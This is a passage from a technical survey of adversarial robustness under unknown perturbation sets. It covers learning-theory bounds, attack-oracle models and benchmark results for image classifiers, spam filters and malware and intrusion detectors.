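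Dai and colleagues attribute the gap they found to the model class or to training. Larger networks narrowed the gap slightly at small distances and not at all at larger ones. This suggests that network size was not the main cause, although training may have failed to find the best settings for the larger networks.

In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) consider learners that may use any classifier for two classes. They prove that the decision boundary of the best robust classifier is close to that of the most accurate one, at a distance at most of order ε or √ε, depending on how regular the latter boundary is.

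With limited data, there may be no training method that is best for both ordinary and robust accuracy. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) proves that, for a range of attack sizes, a learner whose ordinary risk falls as fast as possible with more data cannot also have its robust risk fall as fast as possible. In one case, the excess robust risk is larger by a factor of order n^(1/24), where n is the number of examples. For a million examples this factor is about 1.8, ignoring constants, which is a modest increase.

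### Limits computed from a sample

Nobody can list every input that D may produce, so testers compute conflicts within a sample, which tends to underestimate the least possible risk. Suppose a tester draws one legitimate message and one spam message at random from the row of six. Three of the nine possible pairs conflict. The least risk on the sample is 1/2 for those three pairs and 0 for the other six, so it averages 1/6, half the true value of 1/3.

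This bias has the same direction for every distribution. The best classifier for D has, on average, the same robust risk on a sample as on D, and the best classifier for the sample does at least as well on that sample. The least robust risk on a sample is therefore, on average, no higher than the least robust risk on D.

The bias can be large for images, because two sampled images from different classes are rarely close. When the least risk on a sample is 0, a classifier could be robust on all of those images by memorising them, but this does not show that it could be robust on new ones. The comparison with trained networks is still fair when both figures come from the same images, as in the 2019 experiments, and it shows how far training falls short of the best possible result on its own data.

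In *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, Kim and Kwon (2026) bound how much worse the best classifier for a sample can be on D than the best classifier for D. They replace the hard limit on changes with a penalty that rises smoothly with distance. For inputs made of d numbers, with d at least 3, their general bound is proportional to n^(−1/d). For MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, halving this bound would take 2⁷⁸⁴ times as much data. They also prove a bound that shrinks faster as n grows for data that vary in fewer ways, as images probably do.

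When allowed sets have hard boundaries, a tiny change in the inputs can make the limit jump. Kim and Kwon place one input from each of three equally likely classes at (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and let the adversary change the two coordinates by a total of at most 1. All three inputs can become (0, 0), so the lowest possible robust risk is 2/3. If the third input moves left by any amount, the adversary can no longer turn it into the same point as either of the others, and the lowest possible risk falls to 1/3. A tester can detect such jumps by computing the limit for several maximum sizes of change.

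## What can be guaranteed when the feasible set is unknown

The scores and limits so far assume one fixed relation. In practice, a tester picks a relation S and computes a score for it, while the adversary follows the true relation T, where T(x) is the feasible set of x. How much the score on S implies about robustness under T depends on how S and T overlap and on what else the tester can assume or learn about T.

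### Two filters that one test cannot tell apart

If T includes every pair in S, the adversary can do everything the test allowed and perhaps more, so robust accuracy on S is only an upper bound on robust accuracy on T.

Adding two messages to the example shows how far the true robust accuracy can fall below this bound. Message 7 is a legitimate rewording of messages 1 and 2, and message 8 is a spam rewording of messages 5 and 6. Both have probability 0 under D, so messages 1 to 6 still have probability 1/6 each. S allows one edit along the row, as before. T allows the same edits and also lets messages 1 and 2 become message 7, and messages 5 and 6 become message 8.

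The filters h₁ and h₂ both label messages 1 to 3 legitimate and 4 to 6 spam. Filter h₁ labels both new messages correctly, and h₂ labels both incorrectly.

| Message x | S(x) | T(x) | h₁ on T(x) | h₂ on T(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {1, 2} | {1, 2, 7} | right | errs on 7 |
| 2 | {1, 2, 3} | {1, 2, 3, 7} | right | errs on 7 |
| 3 | {2, 3, 4} | {2, 3, 4} | errs on 4 | errs on 4 |
| 4 | {3, 4, 5} | {3, 4, 5} | errs on 3 | errs on 3 |
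| 5 | {4, 5, 6} | {4, 5, 6, 8} | right | errs on 8 |
| 6 | {5, 6} | {5, 6, 8} | right | errs on 8 |

Both filters score 4/6 on S. On T, h₁ still scores 4/6 and h₂ scores 0. More test mail cannot distinguish them, because no sample from D contains message 7 or 8. A stronger attack or a tighter certificate for S cannot distinguish them either, because they give the same output on every input S allows.

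Assuming that the adversary's extra changes preserve the true label does not help. Every pair that T adds to S joins two messages with the same label, yet h₂ still fails. A tester who assumes only that T includes S has to allow for a T that contains all pairs, under which any filter that assigns both labels scores 0.

If instead S includes every pair in T, a guarantee for S also holds for T, and the score on S is a lower bound on the score on T. This favors testing against a broad relation, although such a relation usually creates more conflicts between inputs with different true labels.

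Often neither relation includes the other, and then the score on S is neither an upper nor a lower bound. Suppose only spammers alter mail, so messages 1 to 3 always arrive unchanged, and spammers can either make one edit or use the rewording in message 8. Then h₁ scores 5/6 and h₂ scores 3/6, although both score 4/6 on S. A relation estimated from examples, such as the fog and lighting sets that Wong and Kolter learn, can also be too wide in some places and too narrow in others.

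### Bounding the gap by how much the features vary

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, ask when a classifier trained against S will also withstand a larger T. They start from a loss, a number that measures how bad a prediction is, and average the worst loss the adversary can cause at each input. They then split the gap between the loss a developer can measure and the loss that matters:

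loss on T − measured loss on S = (loss on T − loss on S) + (loss on S − measured loss on S).

More data reduces the second bracket, which is sampling error, but doesn't change the first, which comes from testing against the wrong adversary. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, it equals robust risk, and the first bracket for h₂ is 1 − 2/6 = 4/6.

To bound the first bracket, they treat a network as a feature extractor φ, which turns an input into a list of numbers, followed by a simpler classifier g that works on those numbers. The *variation* of φ over a relation N is the average, over inputs from D, of the greatest distance between the features of two allowed versions:

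V(φ, N) = average over x of the largest ‖φ(z) − φ(z′)‖ with z and z′ in N(x).

Suppose that g has a Lipschitz bound of σ and that the loss changes by at most ρ per unit change in g's output. If T includes S, then

loss on T − loss on S ≤ ρ × σ × V(φ, T).

The proof treats each input x separately. The worst version of x under S also belongs to T(x), so the distance between its features and those of the worst version under T is at most the variation at x. The two losses therefore differ by at most ρσ times that distance.

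The 0-or-1 loss jumps at the decision boundary, so it has no finite ρ. The theorem therefore does not bound robust accuracy directly. The theorem still helps if the developer uses a smoother loss that is at least 1 for every wrong answer, because the average of such a loss is never below the robust risk.

A developer who does not know T cannot compute V(φ, T). In the row of messages, suppose φ is a single spam score, equal to x − 3.5 for message x, with x from 1 to 6, and a filter labels a message spam when its score is positive.

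| Filter | Score of message 7 | Score of message 8 | Variation over S | Variation over T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | −2 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| h₂ | 2 | −2 | 1.67 | 3.67 |

The variation over S is the same for both filters, although h₂ varies more than twice as much over T. If message 7 scored 1,000, the variation over S would still be 1.67.

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal therefore need an *expansion function* s that satisfies V(φ, T) ≤ s(V(φ, S)) for every feature extractor φ the developer might train, and that falls to 0 as the variation over S does. Whether one exists depends on S, T and the permitted extractors. For example, when S allows no changes, the variation over S is always 0, whatever the variation over T, so no expansion function exists unless the developer severely restricts the extractors.

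They prove that one exists when φ is linear and meets a condition on how unevenly it stretches different directions, S limits one pixel distance, and T adds a limit on another. This holds because a linear map stretches a long step by the same factor as a short step in the same direction. For example, a change of up to 8/255 in each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values has an L2 length of at most 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74. If S allows L2 changes of up to 0.5, also allowing these changes can multiply the variation of a linear φ by at most 1.74/0.5, or about 3.5.

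To use the bound, a developer must assume that T includes S and that an expansion function exists. Computing the bound's value also requires knowing that function. Without knowing it, the developer can still lower the bound for any T that has an expansion function by training φ to vary less over S. But data from S cannot confirm these assumptions, and they may fail for rewordings such as message 7.

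For deep networks, the evidence is only empirical. For each choice of S, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal measured variation in 315 snapshots taken while training 15 networks. In all four pairings of L2 and L∞ limits they tried, a straight line with a fairly small slope lay above every point. This suggests that robustness to one small pixel change partly carries over to another. However, they had to know T to draw the line, and a line fitted to some networks is not guaranteed to hold for others. They acknowledge that the bounds can be loose and that nobody has shown that an expansion function exists for neural networks in general.

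### Learning from a perfect attacker

A learner who cannot describe T may still be able to observe attacks. In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021) study what a learner can achieve with different kinds of access to an attacker, without any assumptions about T.

The most generous kind is a *perfect attack oracle*. The learner submits a classifier h and a labelled input (x, y). The oracle either confirms that h predicts y on all of T(x) or returns a member of T(x) on which h errs. Their simplest method, CycleRobust, uses it as follows:

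1. Query the oracle about the current classifier on each training example in turn.
2. Whenever the oracle returns an altered input z, give z and the original's label to an *online learner*, a program that updates its classifier after each mistake.
3. Stop after a complete pass in which the oracle finds no errors.

Suppose D produces only messages 1, 2, 5 and 6, all four are in the training set, and the learner starts with h₂. The oracle returns message 7 for message 1, and the learner relabels message 7. The oracle then confirms message 2 and returns message 8 for message 5. The learner relabels message 8, and the oracle confirms message 6. On a second pass, the oracle confirms all four messages. The learner has turned h₂ into h₁ with eight queries, without ever seeing a description of T.

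The method must stop because each altered input that the oracle returns is a mistake by the online learner, and a good online learner makes at most L mistakes, where L is the *Littlestone dimension* of the class of classifiers. L is the largest number of mistakes that an opponent can force in the following game, however the learner predicts. In each round, the opponent names an input, the learner predicts its label, and the opponent then announces either label, provided that some classifier in the class agrees with all the labels announced so far. Equivalently, L is the depth of the deepest complete binary tree of inputs in which every path of labels matches some classifier in the class.

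For example, suppose seven messages are in a row, and each of eight filters labels the messages up to some point legitimate and the rest spam. The opponent asks about message 4 and declares the learner's answer wrong, which leaves four filters. A question about message 2 or 6 leaves two, and a third question leaves one, so L is 3. The VC dimension of such filters is 1 however long the row is, but L grows by 1 each time the number of filters doubles. If the threshold can be any real number, the opponent can continue forever and L is infinite.

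If some classifier in the class has zero robust risk under T, CycleRobust needs a number of training examples proportional to (L + log(1/δ))/t to bring the robust risk below t with probability 1 − δ. It queries the oracle about L times per example.

Montasser and colleagues also give a more elaborate method whose sample size depends on the VC dimension d and the *dual VC dimension* d\* rather than on L. The dual VC dimension is the VC dimension after exchanging the roles of inputs and classifiers. However, the method needs a number of queries that is exponential in d and d\* and proportional to L. In 2026, Montasser pointed out that his bagging result reduces the exponential factor to a polynomial one, though the factor L remains.

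Some dependence on L is unavoidable. For every class, there are cases in which any learner needs at least order log log L queries, and for thresholds the number is of order L. To see why, suppose D produces one legitimate message and one spam message. The adversary can give the legitimate message any spam score up to an unknown cut-off and the spam message any score above it. A filter with its threshold exactly at the cut-off makes no errors. A learner who knows T can set the threshold there at once, but a learner who has to search for the cut-off may get only answers that leave infinitely many positions open, even if the learner knows D completely.

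This is the main difference from learning with a known relation. Hanneke and Shaeiri proved that when the relation is known, every class of finite VC dimension is robustly learnable from about as much data as ordinary learning needs. Montasser and colleagues show that when the relation is unknown and can be accessed only through a perfect oracle, a class is learnable exactly when L is finite. Thresholds on a real number, which have a VC dimension of 1, are easy to learn when the relation is known but impossible to learn with only the oracle.

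Computers store numbers with finite precision, so L is finite for any real program, but it may still be too large for a useful guarantee. A threshold stored in 32 bits has an L of about 32. For a network with ten million 32-bit weights, counting the possible classifiers shows only that L is at most 320 million.

A perfect oracle is also hard to build, because someone has to program T into it and finding an error whenever one exists is generally intractable. But the model has a practical advantage when several relations matter. A developer with a perfect oracle for each relation can query them in turn, which amounts to a perfect oracle for their union.

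### Imperfect and live attackers

An *imperfect* oracle is an attack program that may miss errors. The learner can still use it to obtain a classifier that resists future attacks by the same program. The learner runs the program against the current classifier on fresh examples, updates the classifier after each successful attack, and keeps the first one that survives enough examples in a row.

Suppose L is 10, so that the learner goes through at most 11 classifiers. If the program succeeds against one of them more than 1 per cent of the time, the chance that this classifier survives 537 attacks in a row is below 0.99⁵³⁷, or about 0.45 per cent. Across 11 classifiers, the chance of accepting one with such an error rate is below 5 per cent. So, with 95 per cent confidence, the first classifier to survive 537 attacks in a row has an error rate of at most 1 per cent against this program. The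 process takes at most 11 × 537 = 5,907 attacks.

The calculation assumes that some classifier in the class resists the attack program perfectly and that the program does not change. A different program may find errors in the same allowed sets much more often. Montasser and colleagues accept this limitation but see some value in a general procedure that turns any new attack into a defence against it.

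In the third model, the learner faces a live attacker who knows both T and the current classifier. After each successful attack, the learner sees the altered input, learns its true label and updates the classifier. If the learner uses the best online method, at most L attacks can succeed, because each successful attack is a mistake in the game described above. The attacker may change tactics at any time without affecting the bound.

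The lower bound is fairly close to the upper bound for simple classes. For a class of 1,025 thresholds, L is 10, and for some distribution and relation an attacker can succeed at least five times against any learner. For general classes the bounds can be much further apart.

A spam filter fits this model naturally because recipients report what gets through. But the bound limits the number of successful attacks, not the harm they do. A spammer may send one successful message to a million people before the first report arrives. The bound also requires a perfectly robust classifier in the class, so it does not cover the original row of six, where messages 3 and 4 conflict.

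*Robust Online Learning* (2026) also lets the opponent choose the unaltered inputs and their labels. It defines a new dimension, similar to Littlestone's, that controls the number of mistakes. It also considers a learner who has only a prior, meaning a probability for each possible relation.

The table compares the guarantees when some classifier in the class is perfectly robust.

| What the learner has | What is enough for a guarantee | What the guarantee covers |
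|---|---|---|
| A description of T | finite VC dimension | every input T allows |
| A perfect attack oracle for T | finite Littlestone dimension | every input T allows |
| One unchanging attack program | finite Littlestone dimension | future attacks by that program |
| Reports of successful attacks | finite Littlestone dimension | the total number of successes |

If no classifier in the class is perfectly robust, guarantees are still possible with a perfect oracle, but they require many more queries. Montasser and colleagues left this case open for the other two kinds of access.

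### A relation from a known family

A developer usually knows something about T. For instance, they may be sure that the adversary makes small edits but not know how many. Lechner, Pathak and Urner (2023), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Uncertain Perturbation Sets*, assume that T belongs to a known family of relations and ask which families a learner can handle.

The easiest families are *totally ordered*, meaning that for any two relations in the family, one counts as smaller than the other. Relation A counts as smaller than relation B if every classifier in the class that is locally robust at an input under B is also locally robust there under A. Two examples are "at most k edits", with k unknown, and a pixel distance limit of unknown size.

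For these families, a finite VC dimension and ordinary training data are enough if some classifier in the class withstands T perfectly. The learner finds the largest relation in the family that some classifier withstands on the whole training set, and trains against it. T meets this condition, so the chosen relation is at least as large as T, and a classifier robust to it is also robust to T.

If D produces only messages 1, 2, 5 and 6, the usual threshold filter withstands one edit. No filter withstands two edits, because messages 2 and 5 could then both become message 3. The learner therefore trains against one edit, which is safe whether the adversary can make one edit or none.

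Without the assumption that a perfectly robust classifier exists, unaltered data is not enough even for totally ordered families. In the previous section's example of spam filters with 101 features, suppose the learner doesn't know whether the adversary can change nothing or can change every feature by 0.2. The filter that uses all the features is better in the first case, and the filter that uses only the strong feature is better in the second. Unaltered mail looks the same in both cases, so the learner cannot use it to choose between the filters.

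Lechner and colleagues offer two solutions, one of which is a perfect attack oracle. With this oracle, a finite VC dimension is enough for learning when the family is totally ordered, or combines finitely many totally ordered families, even if L is infinite. Knowing the family thus removes the obstacle that made real-valued thresholds unlearnable.

The other is abstention, under the lenient rule that penalises it only on unaltered inputs. A developer who is unsure which of five ordered families contains T can train one filter for each and combine them so that the combined filter answers only when all five agree. When the filter trained for the right family labels an altered message correctly, as it usually does, the others can make the combined filter abstain but cannot make it give a wrong answer. If that filter has a robust risk of 1 per cent, and each of the others errs on 1 per cent of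 unaltered mail, the combined filter fails on at most 5 per cent of mail.

This approach can also work without a family. If some classifier in the class is right on every feasible input, it is one of the classifiers that fit the training data. A filter that labels an input only when all of those classifiers agree therefore never gives a wrong label, whatever T is, but it leaves some ordinary mail unlabeled. Lechner and colleagues prove that a learner can make the unlabeled share small for classes with a finite *disagreement coefficient*, which roughly means that the region of disagreement shrinks in proportion to the error of the remaining classifiers.

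In the eight-message example, if the class contains every possible labelling and the training set is messages 1, 2, 5 and 6, the labels of messages 3, 4, 7 and 8 are undetermined, because a class this rich gives no basis for generalising. The filter therefore abstains on those four. It can no longer be fooled as h₂ was, but a spammer can make it abstain at will, and it would also abstain on any honest message it had not seen before.

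*Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (Montasser, 2023) describes a related algorithm, Rejectron, for a learner given a batch of unlabelled test inputs that an adversary may have chosen freely. Rejectron trains a classifier, then looks for others that agree with it on the training inputs but disagree on many of the test inputs, and rejects the test inputs on which they disagree. For a class of VC dimension d and n examples, the rates of errors on the test inputs and of rejections of ordinary inputs can both be of order √(d/n), up to logarithmic factors. With d = 10 and n = 100,000, √(d/n) is 1 per cent. If most of the batch is adversarial, the algorithm may reject most of it.

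### A relation chosen after training

The results above limit data and queries but not the size of the classifier. Döttling, Grosse and colleagues (2020) show in *Adversarial Examples and Metrics* that size can matter too. They construct a task that a small model can perform robustly under any one distance chosen in advance, but not under a distance chosen after the model is finished.

In a simplified version, each input consists of three encrypted copies of its own label, and each copy needs a different secret key to read. The distance determines which copy the adversary can change, because any change to the other two moves the input farther than the adversary is allowed.

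- A model that stores all three keys reads all three copies and takes a majority vote. The adversary can alter only one copy, so the vote is right under every distance.
- A model with room for one key is also always right if its developer knows the distance, because the developer can store the key to a protected copy.
- If the distance is chosen later, the adversary can pick the one that leaves open the copy this model reads, and replace that copy with an encryption of the opposite label. The model can't read the other two, so it is wrong every time.

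The adversary can find out which key the model has by altering each of the three copies in turn and seeing which one affects the answer. A model with two keys would detect that its copies disagreed, but it could not determine which one the adversary had changed.

The full construction has n copies, and each secret key is ℓ bits long. The distances protect more than half of the copies, so a majority vote with all n keys is always right. The developer can learn the keys from data, because each example also contains a small share of them. The attack generalises the search for the model's key:

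1. Take fresh examples and replace one copy with an encryption of the opposite label.
2. Measure whether this changes the model's accuracy. If it does, mark the copy as one the model reads. If not, leave the replacement in place.
3. Repeat for the remaining copies.
4. Choose a distance that leaves the marked copies open, and replace those copies.

Under the encryption scheme, a model must contain a copy's entire key to read that copy even slightly better than chance. The keys are random, so they cannot be compressed. A model too small to store n/2 keys therefore reads fewer than half of the copies, and some permitted distance always leaves all the copies it reads open to attack.

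Döttling and colleagues illustrate the theorem with n = 10⁴ and ℓ = 10¹⁰. Storing one key takes 10¹⁰ bits (1.25 gigabytes) and is enough if the distance is known in advance. Storing all the keys takes 10¹⁴ bits (12.5 terabytes). By the theorem, a model needs at least n/2 × ℓ = 5 × 10¹³ bits (about 6.25 terabytes) to withstand a distance chosen afterwards. The paper gives this bound as 2.5 × 10¹² bits, which is 20 times too small. The example also sets a parameter to n/4, but using n/4 in place of n/2 would still give 2.5 × 10¹³ bits.

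The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions, such as the hardness of the decisional Diffie–Hellman problem or of learning with errors. The adversary must also be able to query the model and make new encryptions, which requires only short public keys. The limit on the model's size is essential because a large enough model can store every key.

The task is artificial, and the theorem does not show that labels are hidden this way in photographs or emails. It does show that even when a separate compact model can be trained to withstand each of several adversaries, there may be no single compact model that withstands them all. The result does not apply to a developer who can retrain after learning the distance, since a single key is then enough.

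## Experiments with attacks the defender did not plan for

A tester who doesn't know the feasible set can still train a classifier against one kind of change and then attack it with a kind not used in training, called a *withheld* attack type. In the eight-message example, single edits could be the planned attack and the rewordings in messages 7 and 8 the withheld one. Filters h₁ and h₂ both score 4/6 against edits, so no test with edits could tell them apart. Against an adversary who can only reword, h₁ scores 6/6 and h₂ scores 2/6.

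### Image classifiers and unforeseen attacks

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-UA, a benchmark of attacks that image classifiers were not trained to resist. An early version tested 48 networks against eight attacks, including artificial fog, snow and elastic warping. Training against larger L∞ changes kept raising a network's score against L∞ attacks, but the mean score over six other attacks rose at first and then fell from 42.3 to 31.8. A developer who looked only at the L∞ score would have chosen a network that did worse on the other attacks.

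For each attack, the benchmark calculated these scores by adding up a network's accuracies at six sizes of change and dividing by the total for reference networks trained against that attack, so the scores are not robust accuracies. For L∞ changes, the reference networks' accuracies ranged from 84.6 per cent at the smallest size to 12.9 per cent at the largest, with an average of about 60 per cent. A network with half the reference accuracy at every size would score 50, although it classified only about 30 per cent of the attacked images correctly on average. The division makes scores for hard and easy attacks comparable, but it also makes them depend on how good the reference networks are.

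A later revision of the benchmark drops the normalisation. It has 19 attacks, eight of which form the core test. Each attack is a formula A that turns an image x and a list of adjustable numbers u into an altered image, so its allowed set is

N_A(x) = {A(x, u) : ‖u‖ ≤ ε}.

This resembles the sets that Wong and Kolter learned from examples, except that people wrote the formulas. The new score is a network's unweighted average robust accuracy against the eight core attacks, each at medium size. Developers may not train on these eight, but they may use the other 11 to tune a defence. The table gives results in per cent for one network design, ResNet-50, on ImageNet.

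| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Mean over eight attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1 | 1.6 |
| Against L∞ changes up to 2/255 | 69.1 | 6.4 |
| Against L∞ changes up to 4/255 | 63.9 | 7.9 |
| Against L∞ changes up to 8/255 | 54.5 | 10.0 |
| Against L2 changes up to 5 | 56.1 | 13.9 |

In the revision, stronger L∞ training raised the mean. But its training limits went up to only 8/255, compared with 32/255 in the early version, so the revision doesn't retest the larger limits at which the score had fallen.

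Kaufmann and colleagues recommend L2 training as the stronger baseline because of its higher mean. That advantage comes from a single attack, which alters the representation of an image that JPEG compression uses. Under this attack, the L2-trained network in the last row classified 39.7 per cent of images correctly, and the L∞-trained network above it only 6.9 per cent. Over the other seven attacks, the L2-trained network averaged 10.2 per cent and the L∞-trained network 10.4 per cent. With a different eighth attack, they might have recommended L∞ training instead.

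A mean over attacks also assumes that the adversary doesn't choose among them. An attack that overlays coloured shapes reduced the accuracy of these two networks to 0.3 and 0.7 per cent, so neither can score higher than that against an adversary who can use any of the eight attacks. For h₂, the mean over edits and rewordings is 50 per cent, but an adversary who can choose either one always succeeds.

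Most of the altered images seem to keep their true labels. People identified 91.2 per cent of them correctly from a list of options, compared with 95.4 per cent of the unaltered ones. The exception was an attack that imitates a corrupted picture file, where people identified only 80.2 per cent correctly. They marked another 16 per cent of those images as too corrupted or ambiguous, so some of the networks' errors on them may be excusable.

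### Search effort in the same benchmark

For the same allowed sets, measured accuracy can vary widely depending on how effectively the attack searches them. In one comparison, Kaufmann and colleagues measured a mean accuracy of 74.1 per cent when they tried 1,000 random settings per image, and 7.2 per cent when they followed the network's gradients instead.

The amount of search can reverse the ranking of two networks. With random settings and no search, the ordinary ResNet-50 scored 55.2 per cent and the network trained against L∞ changes of 8/255 scored 40.6 per cent. With the full search, they scored 1.6 and 10.0 per cent. A test with random fog and snow would therefore rank the ordinary network higher, although an adversary can defeat it more easily.

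A version of DINOv2, a large network that learned from images without labels, has the highest mean in the benchmark, 27.7 per cent. It classified 15.3 per cent of images correctly under the benchmark's L∞ attack at 4/255, with no training against such attacks. Stronger attacks from AutoAttack reduced this to zero, but reduced the accuracy of the L∞-trained ResNet-50 only from 38.9 to 33.8 per cent. The eight core attacks use the same search method as the weaker L∞ attack, so DINOv2 may lead partly because the search missed some of its errors.

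Some defences did raise mean accuracy against unforeseen attacks. On a set of 100 ImageNet classes, the best network trained against L2 changes averaged 25.0 per cent. Training against changes limited by a perceptual distance, the method of Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, gave 26.2 per cent. Adding a penalty on the variation of the network's features, which Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal had proposed on the basis of their bound, gave 29.5 per cent. The bound was therefore useful for designing a defence, although it gives no guarantee against these attacks.

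### A wider test in 2025

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) studies the practical case where a developer has little training data and starts from a network that someone else has trained. It combines 40 such networks with two robust training losses and three ways of adapting the network, and tests each combination on six image collections, for a total of 1,440 trained classifiers.

All the classifiers were trained against L∞ changes of up to 4/255. The test used 23 perturbation types, of which 12 were adversarial and 11 were common corruptions such as blur, snow and JPEG compression. The adversarial types were AutoAttack's four attacks under each of three distance limits, one of which was the L∞ limit used in training. Four of the 23 types therefore fall within the training relation, and only the other 19 test a different one. The study describes the perturbations as unseen in training,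 which is too strong for those four.

The best combination overall used a convolutional network trained on a large labelled image collection. Its accuracy over the six collections averaged about 66 per cent, with equal weight given to unaltered images, each of the three distance limits and the group of corruptions. On two of the collections, the best combination stayed above 80 per cent in all five categories. These results are much better than those on ImageNet-UA, but the tasks are easier and the changes are more familiar. For instance, nothing in the test resembles an attacker who draws shapes over the picture.

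Networks that did well in one category also tended to do well in the others, with an average rank correlation of about 0.8. This average is taken over absolute values, so it could hide a trade-off between two categories. Among the smallest networks the average was only about 0.6, so a developer who needs a small model can rely less on a score in one category to predict scores in the others. All the perturbations were synthetic, and according to the study a gap with real conditions remains.

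### Adapting when a new attack appears

A developer who can't anticipate every attack may be able to update the classifier when a new one appears. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) require such a defence to keep its loss below one limit during a grace period after the defender discovers a new attack, and below a stricter limit afterwards. The definition therefore doesn't cover damage from an attack that nobody has noticed.

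In their main experiment, they trained a network on CIFAR-10 photographs against L2 changes of up to 0.5, then tested it on three attack types not used in training: slight warping, L∞ changes and colour shifts. The second network in the table was trained the same way, but with an added penalty. For each training image, the penalty grows with the greatest distance that an allowed L2 change can move the network's class scores. Figures in the table are percentages.

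| Test | L2 training | L2 training with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 91.2 | 89.4 |
| L2 changes | 69.7 | 69.8 |
| Warping | 2.1 | 48.2 |
| L∞ changes | 28.4 | 34.0 |
| Colour shifts | 44.9 | 65.5 |
| Worst of the four attacks for each image | 1.2 | 31.3 |

The two networks are almost equally robust to L2 changes, but warping defeats the first nearly every time and the second only about half the time. Measuring only L2 robustness would have missed this difference. The penalty uses only the L2 changes the developer already knows about, and it roughly doubles the training time.

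Dai and colleagues justify the penalty with a bound on the difference between a network's losses under two attacks. Unlike the 2022 bound, theirs doesn't require one relation to contain the other. However, it depends on how far the unknown attack can move the network's scores, so a developer can't compute it in advance. The practical benefit also shrinks as the list of attacks grows. When they tested 12 attack types using a weaker penalty, accuracy against the worst attack for each image rose only from 0.1 to 5.9 per cent, and mean accuracy rose from 44.3 to 48.9 per cent.

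Updating the network against a new attack also made it less robust to earlier ones. Ten more rounds of training on warped images raised the first network's accuracy under warping to 54.5 per cent, but its accuracy under L2 changes fell from 69.7 to 45.5 per cent. After the next update, on L∞ changes, accuracy under warping fell back to 11.2 per cent. With the penalty in place throughout, accuracy was 62.2 per cent under L2 changes after the first update and 47.3 per cent under warping after the second. A developer who reports accuracy only under the newest attack can therefore miss a loss of robustness to earlier ones.

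Mixing old attacks into each update helped too. Once all four attacks were known, a network updated this way, with the penalty, scored 34.9 per cent against the worst attack for each image. Training a new network against all four from the start gave 37.4 per cent but took 61 hours instead of 27. On the other two image collections, training from scratch did better, so the best approach for a developer isn't settled.

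### Malware detectors and attacks that preserve function

Defenders against malware often plan for attacks that change a list of features, but real attackers change a working file. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) compared the two kinds of attack on detectors of malicious PDF files in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*. They repeatedly attacked each detector, added the successful evasions to its training data and retrained it. They retrained one version of each detector on altered feature lists and another on real altered files.

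They then attacked both versions with EvadeML, which alters real files and runs them to check that they still do harm. The table shows how many of 100 malicious test files EvadeML could not alter to escape detection. Two detectors use a file's structure and two use its content.

| Detector | Original | Trained on feature changes | Trained on the real attack | Feature changes, with conserved features protected |
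|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 (structure) | 16 | 62 | 96 | 87 |
| Hidost (structure) | 2 | 70 | 98 | 100 |
| PDFRate, numerical features (content) | 2 | 100 | 96 | not applicable |
| PDFRate, yes-or-no features (content) | 100 | 100 | no retraining needed | 100 |

About a third of the test files could still evade the structure-based detectors after training on feature changes, while training on the real attack gave a much better defence. For the content-based detectors, training on feature changes worked perfectly. How well feature changes substitute for real changes therefore depends on the features.

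Tong and colleagues looked for *conserved features*, which an attacker can't change individually without breaking the file's malicious function. They found eight among SL2013's 6,087 features and seven among Hidost's 961. They then repeated the training on feature changes but didn't let the simulated attacker alter the conserved features. This raised SL2013's result from 62 to 87 and Hidost's from 70 to 100, as the last column shows.

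Training against the smaller relation gave a more robust detector. A guarantee for the larger relation would have covered the smaller one, but retraining never produced such a guarantee. The smaller relation likely worked better because the unrestricted attacker could erase the features that make a file harmful. The detector then had to learn to call feature lists malicious even when no working malware could have them, and many of these lists would look like those of harmless files. Results on ordinary files support this explanation. Hidost's ability to catch malware with very few false alarms fell markedly after unrestricted training and recovered much of the loss when the conserved features were protected.

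The choice of protected features also matters. When the simulated attacker had to preserve only the features related to JavaScript, which an expert might pick first, SL2013 reached 100 but Hidost only 53. With 100 test files, the Hoeffding margin is about 14 points, even if the files are a random sample, so the difference between 62 and 96 is clear, but the difference between 87 and 96 could be due to chance.

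Tong and colleagues next tried five other attacks, which none of the detectors had trained against. Detectors trained on EvadeML did badly, so good results against one real attack, even a powerful one, were a poor guide to results against others. Against one of the new attacks, most of these detectors caught none of the altered files, while those trained with protected features caught all of them. A further attack was designed to defeat the conserved features of PDFRate. A detector that used only those features caught none of the files altered by this attack, but the detector trained on feature changes with those features protected still caught 98 per cent.

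Berger, Dvir and colleagues (2022), in *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?*, made the same comparison for three Android malware detectors. Training on feature changes helped little or not at all against attacks on real apps, and in some cases made detection worse. The gap between the two kinds of retrained detector reached 96 per cent. Unlike in the PDF experiments, training on one real attack sometimes helped against other real attacks.

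The two studies used different attackers, which may explain part of this. EvadeML can query a detector and use its scores to guide the next change. Berger and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows which features the detector uses but has no access to the trained model. They left out attacks that need full knowledge of the model, such as those of Pierazzi and colleagues. An attacker who can study the retrained detector might do much better than the attacks they tested.

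### New families of network attack

Network intrusion detectors look for attacks in records of traffic, called flows. Since examples of future attacks don't exist yet, researchers sometimes alter records of known attacks and use them as substitutes for new ones. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, planned to use such a test set and included some withheld attack families only to check that the altered records behaved like new attacks. They did not, and this mismatch became the subject of the study.

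The data contain about 1.7 million flows, made up of harmless traffic and six families of attack, such as port scans, password guessing and floods of requests. Zaro trained four detectors and set each to raise a false alarm on about 1 per cent of harmless flows. One test altered flows from known families. It could change only the 42 of 82 features that an attacker controls, and could roughly double the value of a typical feature at most. The other test removed one family from the training data, retrained the detector and measured how many unaltered flows of the missing family it caught.

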